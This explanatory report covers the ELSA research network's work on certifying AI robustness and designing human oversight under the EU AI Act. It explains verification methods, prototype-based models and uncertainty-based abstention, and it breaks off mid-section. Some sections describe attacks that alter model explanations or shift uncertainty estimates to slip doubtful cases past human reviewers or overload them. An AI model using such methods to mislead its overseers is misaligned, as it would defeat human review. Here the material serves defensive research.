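# ELSA's work on certifying AI systems and keeping them under human oversight

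## What ELSA is and what it set out to show

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA) is a research network that the European Union funded from September 2022 to August 2026. Its members study how to build AI systems that withstand faults and attacks, protect the data they learn from and stay under human control. The CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a German research institute in Saarbrücken, coordinated the network under the computer scientist Mario Fritz. ELSA was a "virtual" centre that connected existing research groups, many of them members of ELLIS, an older association of European machine-learning researchers.

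Twenty-six institutions and companies founded ELSA. CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, lists one coordinator, 18 participants and seven partners, all in Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The University of Cagliari's *ELSA Project* page puts the budget at €7,434,058.75, which appears to be the EU's share alone. Theobald's *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center*, published when CISPA announced the project, reports about €7.5 million from the EU and another €2.5 million from the UK and Switzerland.

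The first grant covered three years. In June 2025, Engel reported in *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026* that the European Commission had added a fourth. By then, over 220 papers acknowledged ELSA, up from the roughly 120 that CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* reported for the first eighteen months. These totals cover all of the network's topics, so they don't measure how much of the work concerned certification or oversight. ELSA had also given twelve start-ups and small companies €60,000 each. Fifteen more institutions joined in September 2025, according to AImageLab's *ELSA Network Expansion* (2025), and ELLIS Freiburg's *What is ELSA?* reports 47 partners.

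ELLIS's *Final ELSA General Assembly* announced a closing meeting in Saarbrücken for 5–7 May 2026. It is unclear whether a final report has followed. ELSA has a successor, the European Lighthouse for Secure and Safe Intelligent Systems (ELSIS), which CISPA describes in a job advertisement, *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI-Based Research Landscape Mapping, Retrieval Systems*. Fritz coordinates ELSIS too, but the German research ministry funds it instead of the EU. Two of its three research lines continue ELSA's work on robustness and on human oversight. A second CISPA advertisement, *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI-Based Technology Forecasting, Foresight & Trustworthy AI Policy*, adds plans for a new research agenda, at least four policy papers and technical advice to European standards bodies. CISPA gives neither a start date nor a budget for ELSIS.

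### Three grand challenges

ELSA's members organised their research around three "grand challenges". They set these out in a Strategic Research Agenda, *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI*, published on 31 August 2023, a year into the project.

The challenge *Technical robustness and safety* addresses a known weakness of deep learning, the family of methods behind most current AI. A slight change to an input can make a model give a wrong answer, and an attacker can search for such changes. Developers usually train a model to do well on average, which can leave worst cases for an attacker to find. A defence that has only survived the attacks its designers tried may fail against a new one, which leads to an arms race between attackers and defenders. ELSA proposed to avoid this where possible by proving that whole classes of attack cannot succeed. The challenge was called "Robustness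 guarantees and certification" in the original grant.

*Robust private collaborative learning* asks how several hospitals or companies can train a model together without exposing their data to one another.

The *human agency and oversight* challenge covers whether people who use a model's output or live with its effects can understand it well enough to judge it, and whether they have the authority and institutional backing to overrule it. It therefore includes technical work on interpretable models and research on law and governance.

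This report focuses on robustness and human oversight, because anyone who has to vouch for a high-risk AI system needs to know whether it keeps working when something disturbs its input, and whether a person can catch the failure when it doesn't. It leaves out privacy, which is a large subject of its own.

Four researchers from the University of Cagliari in Italy (Ambra Demontis, Angelo Sotgiu, Maura Pintor and Battista Biggio) led the writing of the report on which the agenda's robustness chapter is based. Marta Kwiatkowska of Oxford contributed to that report, and Mark Niklas Müller of ETH Zürich contributed to the agenda. Oxford and ETH were founding members, but Cagliari seems to have led the work on robustness.

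The leadership of the oversight programme is better documented. According to Lancaster University's *ELSA* page, Lancaster led it, working with the University of Birmingham and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Plamen Angelov of Lancaster headed the programme, and Karen Yeung, a legal scholar at Birmingham, was one of the lead authors of its founding report. All three institutions are British, so institutions outside the EU led ELSA's work on human oversight, which became a duty in EU law.

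### From seven requirements to legal duties

Two of the grand challenges take their names from ethics guidelines that the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in 2019. The guidelines were voluntary and set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, turned much of their content into law for "high-risk" systems. These are roughly AI systems that serve as safety components in products such as medical devices, or that people use in sensitive fields such as recruitment and border control. The Act has no official table matching its provisions to the seven requirements, but their subjects correspond fairly clearly.

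| Requirement in the guidelines | Nearest duty for high-risk systems in the adopted Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight (Article 14) |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15); risk management (Article 9) |
| Privacy and data governance | Data governance (Article 10); privacy itself remains mostly a matter for the EU's data protection law |
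| Transparency | Information and instructions for the organisation using the system (Article 13) |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No article of its own; Article 10 requires checks of the data for bias, and Article 27 requires some users to assess effects on fundamental rights |
| Environmental and societal well-being | No general duty; Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct |
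| Accountability | Technical documentation, logging and quality management (Articles 11, 12 and 17) |

Article 14 requires providers (the companies or bodies that develop a system and put it on the market) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) or do both. The measures must fit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

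The article also lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, spot anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. They must also be able to interpret an output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. When a system uses faces or other biometric data to identify people remotely, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities.

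Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Providers must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in itself or its surroundings, and providers may use measures such as backup or fail-safe arrangements to achieve this. If the system keeps learning after sale, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. The cybersecurity duty covers attacks specific to AI: poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, theft of confidential information, and adversarial examples (inputs crafted to make a model err).

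Neither Article 14 nor Article 15 contains a numerical threshold. Article 15 does not require a mathematical proof of robustness, and Article 14 has no test of whether overseers catch mistakes. Technical standards are supposed to supply much of that detail.

ELSA's agenda is an unreliable guide to these provisions. It predates the adopted text by more than nine months and loosely describes the Commission's proposal instead. It lists the duties for high-risk systems as equality, transparency, and robustness with safety and security, plus an assessment before the system goes on sale. "Equality" did not become an article. The agenda omits human oversight as a separate duty, although the proposal already had an article on it, and mentions it only as a benefit of transparency. This omission is odd because oversight is one of the network's three main aims.

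The agenda is more useful on trade-offs between requirements, which a list tends to hide. With limited training data, a developer may be unable to combine high accuracy with strong guarantees of robustness or privacy. ELSA also cites research in which robustness conflicts with fairness, and privacy with transparency. A provider who tries to maximise each of the seven requirements may therefore be attempting something impossible.

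### Two meanings of "certification"

In this field, "certification" has two quite different meanings, and ELSA's members worked on both. CORDIS reports that the robustness researchers developed more efficient "certifiable mechanisms", which are mathematical. It also reports that the oversight researchers held workshops and interviews on AI certification as practised by people and institutions.

*Robustness certification* is a proof about a model. Suppose a model *f* sorts medical scans into "tumour" and "no tumour", and let *x* be one scan. A certificate of radius ε at *x* establishes that

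*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε.

This means the model gives the same answer for every altered scan *x*′ whose distance from the original, by a chosen measure, is at most ε. Some methods prove this outright, and others establish it with a stated probability. Either way, the guarantee applies only to this model and this kind of alteration, so a bound on small changes to pixel values may not cover a scan from a different machine. The guarantee also doesn't show that the answer is correct, because a model can provably give the same wrong answer for all of these scans.

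In *third-party certification*, an independent body attests that a system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated requirements. The evidence might be test results, documents or an audit of how the company works. ELSA was wary of this kind of certification. The agenda notes that the proposed AI Act placed considerable faith in standards and certification from non-state bodies, and considers the effectiveness and legitimacy of these arrangements unknown. Part of the worry is democratic, because private organisations would in practice decide what a public law requires. Some ELSA participants had nevertheless joined a working group of the engineering association IEEE on a standard for explainable AI.

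An independent assessor can use a proof as evidence, but neither sort of certification implies the other. An assessor may pass a system based on tests alone. A hospital could also buy a scan classifier that has excellent robustness proofs but whose output no doctor has the time or information to question.

### The order of the work: MLTrustOps

ELSA proposed a development cycle called MLTrustOps for turning the abstract requirements into a working product. It starts from MLOps ("machine learning operations"), a common industrial routine in which developers prepare data, train a model, package it with the software it needs, validate it on separate data, deploy it and monitor it. ELSA objects that nothing in this routine tests for security or privacy, or helps developers make a model robust. MLTrustOps adds a stage at the beginning and three "pillars" along the way.

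The added stage comes before any training. The developers write down the legal, ethical and practical requirements and analyse how the system could fail or be misused. This includes a threat model, an explicit statement of what an attacker or a disturbance can do. For the scan classifier, it might include noise up to a certain strength, images from unfamiliar scanners, and an insider who can alter files but cannot see the model. The developers then turn the requirements into things they can measure. They also need a risk analysis to decide which threats to protect against, since absolute security is rarely possible. ELSA observes that many laws also require only appropriate protection, and Article 15 does too.

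The first pillar is *trustworthy training*. Developers clean the data and choose training methods that build in the properties they need, such as certifiable robustness, fairness or privacy. Tools that explain a model's behaviour help them debug it. For example, developers may find that the classifier has learned to recognise a hospital's label on the scan instead of the tumour.

*Trustworthy testing* uses two methods from software engineering. In unit testing, developers test the model alone against the threats and unusual cases they identified at the start. In integration testing, they test it together with the product's other components, since new failures can appear when these are combined. ELSA acknowledges that automating these tests needs further research. No set of tests can include every situation a system will meet, so ELSA prefers a formal guarantee wherever one is available and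 treats extensive testing as the next best option.

*Trustworthy monitoring* begins once the system is in use. It is meant to detect attacks, malfunctions and shifts in the incoming data early enough for someone to react, and to help the whole system recover. For failures that nobody foresaw, ELSA relies on methods from older safety engineering, namely duplicate sensors and additional technical or human controls.

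The order matters because each task depends on an earlier one. A robustness proof covers a defined set of disturbances, so it requires a threat model. Monitoring and the people in charge must handle whatever the proofs and tests don't cover, so those people need to know where the guarantees stop. An outside assessor can then judge whether the evidence from all these stages meets the legal requirements.

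MLTrustOps remains a proposal, and the agenda contains no example of a team that followed it from start to finish. It also covers robustness more fully than human oversight, the other half of ELSA's programme. Robustness is part of training, testing and monitoring, while oversight has no pillar of its own and serves mainly as a fallback for unexpected problems. Article 14 requires providers to design for oversight before a system goes on sale. A provider using the cycle would therefore have to specify in the first stage, alongside the threat model, who will review the classifier's output, how much time they will have, and what they can do if they disagree with it.

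## Proving that a model withstands disturbances

ELSA's agenda describes an arms race between attacks and defences as sometimes unavoidable but "neither satisfying nor sustainable", since any promise about a system no longer holds once someone finds a new attack. A proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they fall under the kind of disturbance it defines. To obtain a proof, a provider has to define the disturbance, state what must remain true under it, choose a method of proof and interpret the result.

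### From threat model to formula

The threat model that a provider writes in the first stage of MLTrustOps might include "noise up to a certain strength". A proof needs a number, ε, for that maximum strength and a way of measuring the noise. With the ℓ∞ distance, every pixel of a scan may change by up to ε at the same time. With the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε, so the more one pixel changes, the less the others may change.

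Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) survey methods for proving robustness in *When to Trust AI* and acknowledge the ELSA grant. A certificate of radius ε guarantees that the model gives the same answer for every *x*′ within ε of the input *x*. Their definition of local robustness is stricter because it also requires that answer to be the correct class *y*, so that *f*(*x*′) = *y*. A provider can therefore check it only on labelled test data. Once the system is in use, nobody knows the correct class in advance, so a certificate can guarantee only that the answer would not change.

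"Locally" means that the proof concerns one input. Providers can repeat the proof over a test set and report the share of inputs certified. They can also look for the largest ε at which the property still holds, called the *maximal safe radius*. For one traffic sign, Kwiatkowska and Zhang report a proof of safety up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.463 and a best upper limit on the radius of about 3, so the true radius lies between the two.

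### Bound propagation and exact verification

Kwiatkowska co-wrote one of the two 2017 papers with which the survey begins its history of the field. Both adapted formal verification, a way of proving software correct, to neural networks. A toy model shows how the main methods work. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Suppose a model has two inputs and computes the score

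*s* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) − 0.4,

where a positive score means class A. At *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.5, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the model answers A. Does it still answer A if each input can move by up to ε?

The simplest form of *bound propagation* carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network. With ε = 0.1, *x*₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and *x*₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The first unit receives at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. The second also receives 0.3 to 0.7. The score therefore lies between 0.2 and 1.0, which certifies class A.

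With ε = 0.2, each unit's input ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and the bounds on the score widen to −0.2 and 1.4. The method can no longer rule out a negative score, even though none is possible. Both units stay positive, so *x*₂ cancels out and the score is 2*x*₁ − 1.4, which has a minimum of 0.2 at *x*₁ = 0.8. The interval method's lower bound is too low because the calculation lets *x*₂ be 0.7 in one unit and 0.3 in the other at the same time. For this model, intervals can certify only disturbances below 0.15, half the true limit of 0.3.

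One remedy is to pass formulas through the network instead of plain numbers, so that terms like *x*₂ can cancel. If a unit's input could be either positive or negative, the method encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. The toy example has no such unit at ε = 0.2, so the method finds the exact minimum. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines add up and the bounds loosen again.

*Branch and bound* reduces the remaining looseness by splitting the problem into smaller ones. Halving the range of *x*₂ in the example raises the interval method's lower bound from −0.2 to 0, which is not quite enough for a proof. Halving each half raises the bound to 0.1 and certifies all four pieces. Researchers call the method "complete" because, in principle, it can always prove or disprove the property with enough splitting, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

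*Exact verification* translates the entire network into constraints and uses a solver to check whether any permitted input produces a wrong class. Each ReLU that could be on or off gets a yes-or-no variable, so *k* such units allow up to 2^*k* combinations. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the property holds. If it finds one, the provider has a real adversarial example to study.

An ELSA-funded study with two Oxford co-authors shows how quickly such proofs become computationally demanding. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a solver 798 robustness questions about three small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The solver had an hour for each question and ran out of time on 474 of them, or 59%. This somewhat overstates the difficulty, because they deliberately added questions near the point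 where robustness breaks down, which are the hardest, and used a general-purpose solver that isn't state of the art.

Bosman and colleagues tested whether a solver could reuse its work on one question to answer a similar one. The search for the maximal safe radius involves nearly the same question at many values of ε. When the network was robust at both the old and the new value, reuse cut the average time by 89–97%, depending on the network. It also resolved many of the questions that had timed out, but the paper's text gives their number as 300, while the figures in its table add up to 255. When there was an adversarial example at both values, reuse made the solver about five times slower. Reuse between different networks, which could help a provider recertify an updated model, cut the average time by 64% but slowed down 43 of 133 cases.

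### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* avoids analysing the inside of the network. It adds random Gaussian noise of strength σ to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and returns the most common class. This procedure is in effect a new, "smoothed" model. If the most common class has a probability of at least *p* under the noise, the smoothed model's answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

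*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. At *p* = 0.5 it shrinks to zero.

The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works for networks that are far too large for a solver. But the deployer must run the smoothed model, with all the noisy copies of each input, because the original model has no certificate. Because *p* is estimated from a sample, providers have to use a cautious lower estimate, and the certificate holds only with a stated confidence such as 99.9%. Stronger noise increases *R* directly but also makes the input harder to classify, which lowers *p* and often the accuracy.

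### Reading the answer

| Method | If it succeeds | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | The property holds for every input in the region | An adversarial example, or a timeout |
| Bound propagation alone | The property holds for every input in the region | No conclusion, as with ε = 0.2 above |
| Bound propagation with branch and bound | The property holds for every input in the region | An adversarial example, or a timeout |
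| Randomised smoothing | The smoothed model's answer holds within *R*, with the stated confidence | The method abstains |

Even a successful proof may not hold exactly in practice, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affected an annual contest between verification tools, which is independent of ELSA. An input very close to the decision boundary could count as an adversarial example on one software version and not on another. The organisers used a single version to make their rulings reproducible, but they concede that this doesn't settle such borderline cases in general. A provider should leave some margin and recheck borderline cases on the software and hardware that customers will use.

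Verifiers can also have bugs, so running two independent ones is a sensible precaution. The competition deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and awarded 10 for a correct one. Two researchers built the second-place verifier, Vibecheck, in two months, mostly by having Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code write it. Good verifiers evidently take much less work to build than they used to.

### Certifying the explanation

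An attacker may change the explanation for a model's classification without changing the classification itself. Attribution methods produce a map of the pixels that mattered most for a classification. An imperceptible change to a scan could make this map highlight healthy tissue while the model still answers "tumour".

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, developed a defence with ELSA funding. They label the top *K*% of pixels in a map "important" and the rest "unimportant", then repeat this for 100 noisy copies of the image. They certify a pixel if they can establish with 99.9% confidence that its label has a probability above 75%, and leave it grey otherwise. Their noise level of 0.15 gives a radius of 0.15 × Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.10. Earlier work had certified only a similarity score for the whole map, so readers couldn't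 tell which parts to trust.

Anani and colleagues applied this to 12 attribution methods and five image classifiers, using 100 photographs that the models had classified with high confidence. The best methods overall were RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the output changes, and LRP, which traces the output backwards through the network. Most other methods that work backwards from the output produced almost no certifiable pixels when applied directly to the input image.

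Two of these methods had very high certification rates when applied to the network's last layer, but their maps were a nearly constant grid pattern. In a test with four photographs pasted together, they were no better than chance at pointing to the right one. Because explanations can be provably stable but useless, the researchers also measured whether certified pixels were in the right place and whether deleting them reduced the model's confidence.

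The guarantee also covers only quite small changes. A photograph in this experiment has 150,528 colour values. An ℓ2 budget of 0.10 allows a change of 0.10 to one value, or of about 0.00026 to every value. If the values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.00026 is about a fifteenth of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Most methods certified fewer pixels at larger radii. Raising the required probability to 95% left no certified pixels, which was inevitable with 100 copies. A pixel with a probability of exactly 95% would keep its label in all 100 copies about 0.6% of the time, more than the 0.1% error that the researchers allowed. More copies would help but require more computation. RISE already uses 6,000 masks per map, so certifying one image takes some 600,000 runs of the classifier.

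### Attacks on uncertainty estimates

Many models also report how uncertain they are, and a system can use this to decide which cases a person should check. An attacker might lower the reported uncertainty to get a doubtful case past the reviewer, or raise it everywhere to overload the reviewer. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) asked whether adversarial training, an existing defence, also helps against these attacks. In adversarial training, developers attack the model while it is learning so that it learns to resist. ELSA's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, a presentation of the network's results, lists this study and the one on explanations as examples of work across its topics.

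In theory, adversarial training makes models less confident. Suppose there are two classes and the true probability of the first is *z*. Ordinary training ideally leads the model to output *z*, while adversarial training leads it to output *z* − β(2*z* − 1), where β measures the strength of the attack. With *z* = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the adversarially trained model outputs 0.82. An attacker must then shift the output further to create false confidence. Ledda and colleagues note that this result covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an ideal equilibrium.

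They then attacked 23 publicly available, adversarially trained models, 15 for the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset and eight for the larger photographs of ImageNet. For 8,000 images from each dataset, they measured how far an attacker could raise or lower the entropy of the model's output, a standard measure of uncertainty. The average gap between the highest and lowest values ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10, out of a maximum of 2.30, and from 1.35 to 2.27 on ImageNet, out of a maximum of 6.91. These figures exclude one CIFAR-10 model with a much smaller gap, because its design is known to hinder this type of attack, so the attack probably understated the gap.

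Adversarial training seems to protect uncertainty estimates less well than the researchers claim. They conclude that no special defence is needed, but an attacker could still move the uncertainty by 15–40% of the scale, and nine of the 23 models were overconfident after the attack (two of them slightly so beforehand). One model was especially bad at telling objects from classes it had never seen apart from familiar ones. Its score fell from 0.84 to 0.35, where 0.5 is guessing, so it had become more certain about the unfamiliar objects. Yet this model still classified 64% of images correctly in the standard robustness benchmark, so protecting a model's answers doesn't guarantee that its uncertainty is safe.

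The experiment also included no undefended models, so the claim that these do far worse rests on the team's earlier work. Because the evidence comes from attacks instead of proofs, a stronger attack could widen all of these gaps. ELSA's research therefore still depends partly on the arms race between attacks and defences that ELSA hopes to escape.

### What proofs and tests miss

A proof covers only the disturbances in its threat model. ELSA concedes that most certification methods cover small numerical changes, while many real disturbances, such as a moving object or different lighting, are hard to express as a distance between pixel values. Its agenda gives the example of a car that learned to read street signs in sun and rain and then encounters snow. A snowy image may be far outside any radius that a provider can certify. ELSA planned to extend certification to such changes, and Kwiatkowska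 and Zhang also listed this extension as an open problem in 2023.

Testing can cover disturbances such as snow, but ELSA warns that it usually makes a model look more robust than it is. Sometimes an attack does not work properly, and the tester mistakes its failure for a strong defence. The attack probably did not work properly on the CIFAR-10 model that Ledda and colleagues set aside. ELSA's researchers developed debugging tools to catch such failures.

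Proofs and tests complement each other well for disturbances that both can handle. A proof gives a distance within which the model is safe, and a successful attack gives a distance at which it isn't. If the two distances are close, the provider knows the model's robustness quite precisely. If they are far apart, as with the traffic sign, the provider should rely on the lower, proven distance until someone narrows the gap.

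### Large models and language models

The 2026 competition shows roughly the scale at which verification researchers work. Its largest listed network is VGG-16, an image classifier from the mid-2010s with 138 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns. But the number of parameters only partly determines how hard a network is to verify. One benchmark has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs that can vary. Another uses vision transformers, image models with the same basic architecture as today's language models, and its designers had to shrink them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. This benchmark allows each colour value to change by just 1/255, and its models classify only about 60% of undisturbed images correctly.

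For text, Ladner and colleagues list a sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. Large language models have billions of parameters, far more than anything in the competition's overview. Randomised smoothing scales better to large models, but a developer can't add Gaussian noise to a word the way they can to a pixel.

It is also unclear what counts as a "small change" to a sentence. Swapping one word may leave the meaning intact or reverse it. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe research in which text classifiers trained to withstand word substitutions still failed when the sentence structure or meaning changed. They argue for a definition of robustness that accounts for things like negation and sarcasm. A chatbot has no fixed set of classes, so "the same answer" needs a definition too. Certification is therefore more plausible for a narrow component, such as a filter that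 sorts requests into "allowed" and "blocked", than for the chatbot as a whole.

### What robustness costs

ELSA expects that making a model more robust will usually reduce its performance at its main task. For a sense of the levels involved, the most robust ImageNet model in Ledda and colleagues' study classified 79% of ordinary images correctly and 60% under attack. A hospital might reasonably prefer a less robust scan classifier that makes fewer mistakes on ordinary scans, especially if attackers have little access to its images. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of both accuracy and robustness, so the provider has to justify this choice.

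ELSA's agenda mentions a conflict between robustness and fairness, which an average can easily hide. A provider might certify 90% of scans overall but a far smaller share of those from patients with a rare condition. Reporting the certified share for each group would reveal the problem, although it wouldn't solve it.

The mathematics of robustness can also help with fairness. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a method that treats two similar people as slightly disturbed versions of each other and gives a proven limit on how much the model's outputs for them can differ. Developers can also use the method during training. The guarantee weakened as the researchers allowed larger differences between "similar" people. It also depends on how one measures similarity, which is partly an ethical question.

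Privacy protection can interfere with both robustness and fairness. The usual technique, differential privacy, limits how much any one person's data can affect the trained model, typically by adding noise during training. This tends to reduce accuracy, and ELSA cites evidence that it can conflict with fairness. In 2023, ELSA considered its effect on robustness an open question. Until there are reliable rules, a provider that adds privacy protection to a certified model should repeat the robustness proofs and the checks for each group, because the old certificates don't apply to the retrained model.

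## Designing human oversight that works

When a model fails in a way that no robustness certificate covers, someone has to notice and act. ELSA argues that people can't do this reliably with most deep-learning models.

ELSA argues that the people who use a system or live with its decisions need to understand why it produces its outputs, both in general and in the case in front of them. Otherwise they can't anticipate what it will do next, so meaningful oversight is impossible and nobody can be confident that the system will keep to the values it is supposed to respect. Until models become interpretable enough, ELSA concludes, systems built on them "cannot be characterised as 'safe and secure AI'". Taken literally, this would rule out most of today's deep learning systems, however accurate they are.

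ELSA also names obstacles that better interpretability wouldn't remove. Many systems work too fast and on too large a scale for close supervision. Their training data may be of doubtful quality or legality. It can also be hard to tell who controls what when many companies contribute to one product.

### Understanding a model or knowing when it errs

People rely on many things without understanding how they work. A doctor can use a blood test well without knowing the chemistry, if they know how often it is wrong and for which patients. Similarly, a reviewer may only need to know when a model errs.

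*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework from outside ELSA, supports much of this view. It describes monitoring as a search for signs of trouble, which overseers must be able to access, notice and interpret correctly. These signs can include an explanation of the model's reasoning, a low confidence score, an output that breaks a rule of the field, or a mismatch with an external benchmark. Overseers also need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention that is feasible at that moment. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which doesn't always require insight into the model.

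People overseeing an AI system need to know how reliable each output is, as well as the system's average error rate. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of scans, a doctor can't tell from that figure which scans to doubt. Error rates also come from past data and may not hold for a new scanner or another hospital's patients.

An error rate also cannot show whether a model's output is based on acceptable reasons. Lancaster University, which led this part of ELSA, wants people to be able to judge whether an output is "normatively justified based on reasons". Suppose a credit model predicts defaults accurately but relies on postcodes that stand in for ethnicity. A loan officer who knows only its error rate would have no grounds to object.

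ELSA's claim therefore seems too strong when the goal is to catch errors, but more convincing when the goal is to judge reasons. The claim is also hard to apply because ELSA has no threshold for "interpretable enough". In its agenda, ELSA doubts that a universal measure is possible without involving people, since interpretability depends on what people understand.

### Models that point to similar cases

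The Lancaster group prefers building models that are interpretable by design to explaining finished ones, because an explanation added afterwards may not match how the model reached its answer. The group specialises in *prototype-based* classifiers, whose decisions can be explained by showing similar examples from their training data.

Angelov, Kangin and Zhang, in *IDEAL*, give a general recipe. An existing neural network turns each image *x* into a list of numbers, φ(*x*), that describes its features. The developers select representative training images, the prototypes. To classify a new image, the system finds the prototype *p* with the smallest distance

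‖φ(*x*) − φ(*p*)‖

and returns that prototype's class. The justification for "tumour" is then a stored scan of a tumour that the reviewer can look at. This works best if the prototypes are real images. Some selection methods average several images instead, and the average may not correspond to any actual patient.

*ProtoMedX* (Lopez Pellicer, Mariucci and colleagues, 2025) tested a more elaborate version with ELSA funding. It used spine scans and medical records from 4,160 UK National Health Service patients to distinguish normal bones, osteopenia (moderate bone loss) and osteoporosis. The model stores six prototypes per class, each a real patient. The three prototypes most similar to a new patient vote on the class, and closer ones count for more. The model's confidence is the winning class's share of the vote. Doctors can see the three earlier patients' clinical details and which of the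 new patient's features are unusual for the predicted class.

The model classified 89.8% of the 832 test patients correctly, compared with 89.6% for a version with an ordinary neural output layer instead of the vote. The difference is about two patients, so the vote made the model more explainable without measurably reducing its accuracy. Average confidence was 85.3% for correct answers and 48.9% for wrong ones, so low confidence is a useful warning. But these averages don't show how many of the roughly 85 errors were made with high confidence, and a doctor would probably find those hardest to catch.

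It is also unclear how the software calculates confidence. In one example, all three prototypes belonged to the predicted class, so the published formula should give 100%, but the paper reports 91.4%. The task is somewhat artificial too, because the scanner already produces the bone-density score that defines the three classes. Most importantly for oversight, Lopez Pellicer and colleagues report no test of whether doctors catch more errors when they see the prototypes.

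A prototype doesn't show why the model rates two patients as similar, and Angelov and colleagues concede that the similarity measure is often not interpretable itself. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) had already demonstrated the problem on ProtoPNet, an earlier model. It showed that two images can be close together inside the network without looking alike to a person, and that specially crafted noise or even JPEG compression could make the model's explanations misleading.

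Two other ELSA-funded projects tried to make the comparison more informative. *COMIX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) matches regions of a new image to regions of training images, so a reviewer can see which parts the model treats as similar. It uses a type of network whose calculation for each image reduces to a single linear step, which lets it trace the regions directly from the calculation.

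*ProtoMedAgent* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and colleagues, 2026) turns the bone model's prototypes into written reports. A language model that has to explain raw similarity scores tends to invent similarities that fit the prediction. The system therefore lists findings for the new patient and for each prototype, and computes which ones they share. One language model writes a report from this list, and another checks the draft against it. The reports scored 91.2% on a measure of how faithfully they reproduced the comparison, against 46.2% when a language model worked directly from the retrieved evidence. However, the visual findings come from a separate AI model that describes the scans, so a report can match the list perfectly and still miss why the classifier rated the patients as similar.

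### When the AI should step back

In another example, the bone model mistook osteoporosis for osteopenia with only 47% confidence. Should a doctor see such an answer at all?

In *When Should Algorithms Resign?*, Bhatt and Sargeant (2024) propose that organisations decide in advance where people should work without AI and build these limits into the system, an approach they call *algorithmic resignation*. Umang Bhatt was a lead author of ELSA's founding report on oversight, but this article doesn't count as ELSA's work because it acknowledges the Alan Turing Institute and the General Sir John Monash Foundation.

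An organisation might withdraw the AI when a prediction is very uncertain or a case is unlike the training data. It might also consider the user, since a junior doctor may benefit more from assistance than a senior one, and the setting. A law firm, for example, could allow a chatbot for internal research but forbid it for communication with clients. This withdrawal, called resignation, can mean blocking access completely or just displaying a disclaimer. Bhatt and Sargeant suggest a disclaimer where a block would be too strict or would lead to unequal treatment.

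The article is a short proposal with no experiment. It assumes that people would probably decide worse if they saw uncertain predictions. Two years later, both authors helped write a paper that calls this kind of assumption "frequently unwarranted".

### Withholding a prediction or flagging it

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which ELSA helped fund, compares two ways of handling uncertain predictions. With *selective abstention*, the system withholds the prediction and a person decides. With *selective friction*, the person sees the prediction with a yellow flag warning that it is uncertain.

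Both need a rule for what counts as uncertain. For a prediction with two possible outcomes, Sargeant and colleagues use the entropy

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the model's probability for one of the outcomes. Entropy is 0 bits when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at *p* = 0.5. They leave the threshold to each application. With a threshold of 0.9 bits, for example, the system would intervene whenever *p* is between about 0.32 and 0.68. A probability of 0.60 has an entropy of 0.97 bits and triggers the rule, while 0.75 has 0.81 bits and doesn't.

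The rule doesn't refer to sex or ethnicity, but it can still affect groups differently. The table uses invented numbers for two groups of 1,000 loan applicants. If the probabilities are accurate, 500 people in each group would repay. The model has less data about group B, perhaps because its members have shorter credit histories, so it gives more of them a probability near the middle.

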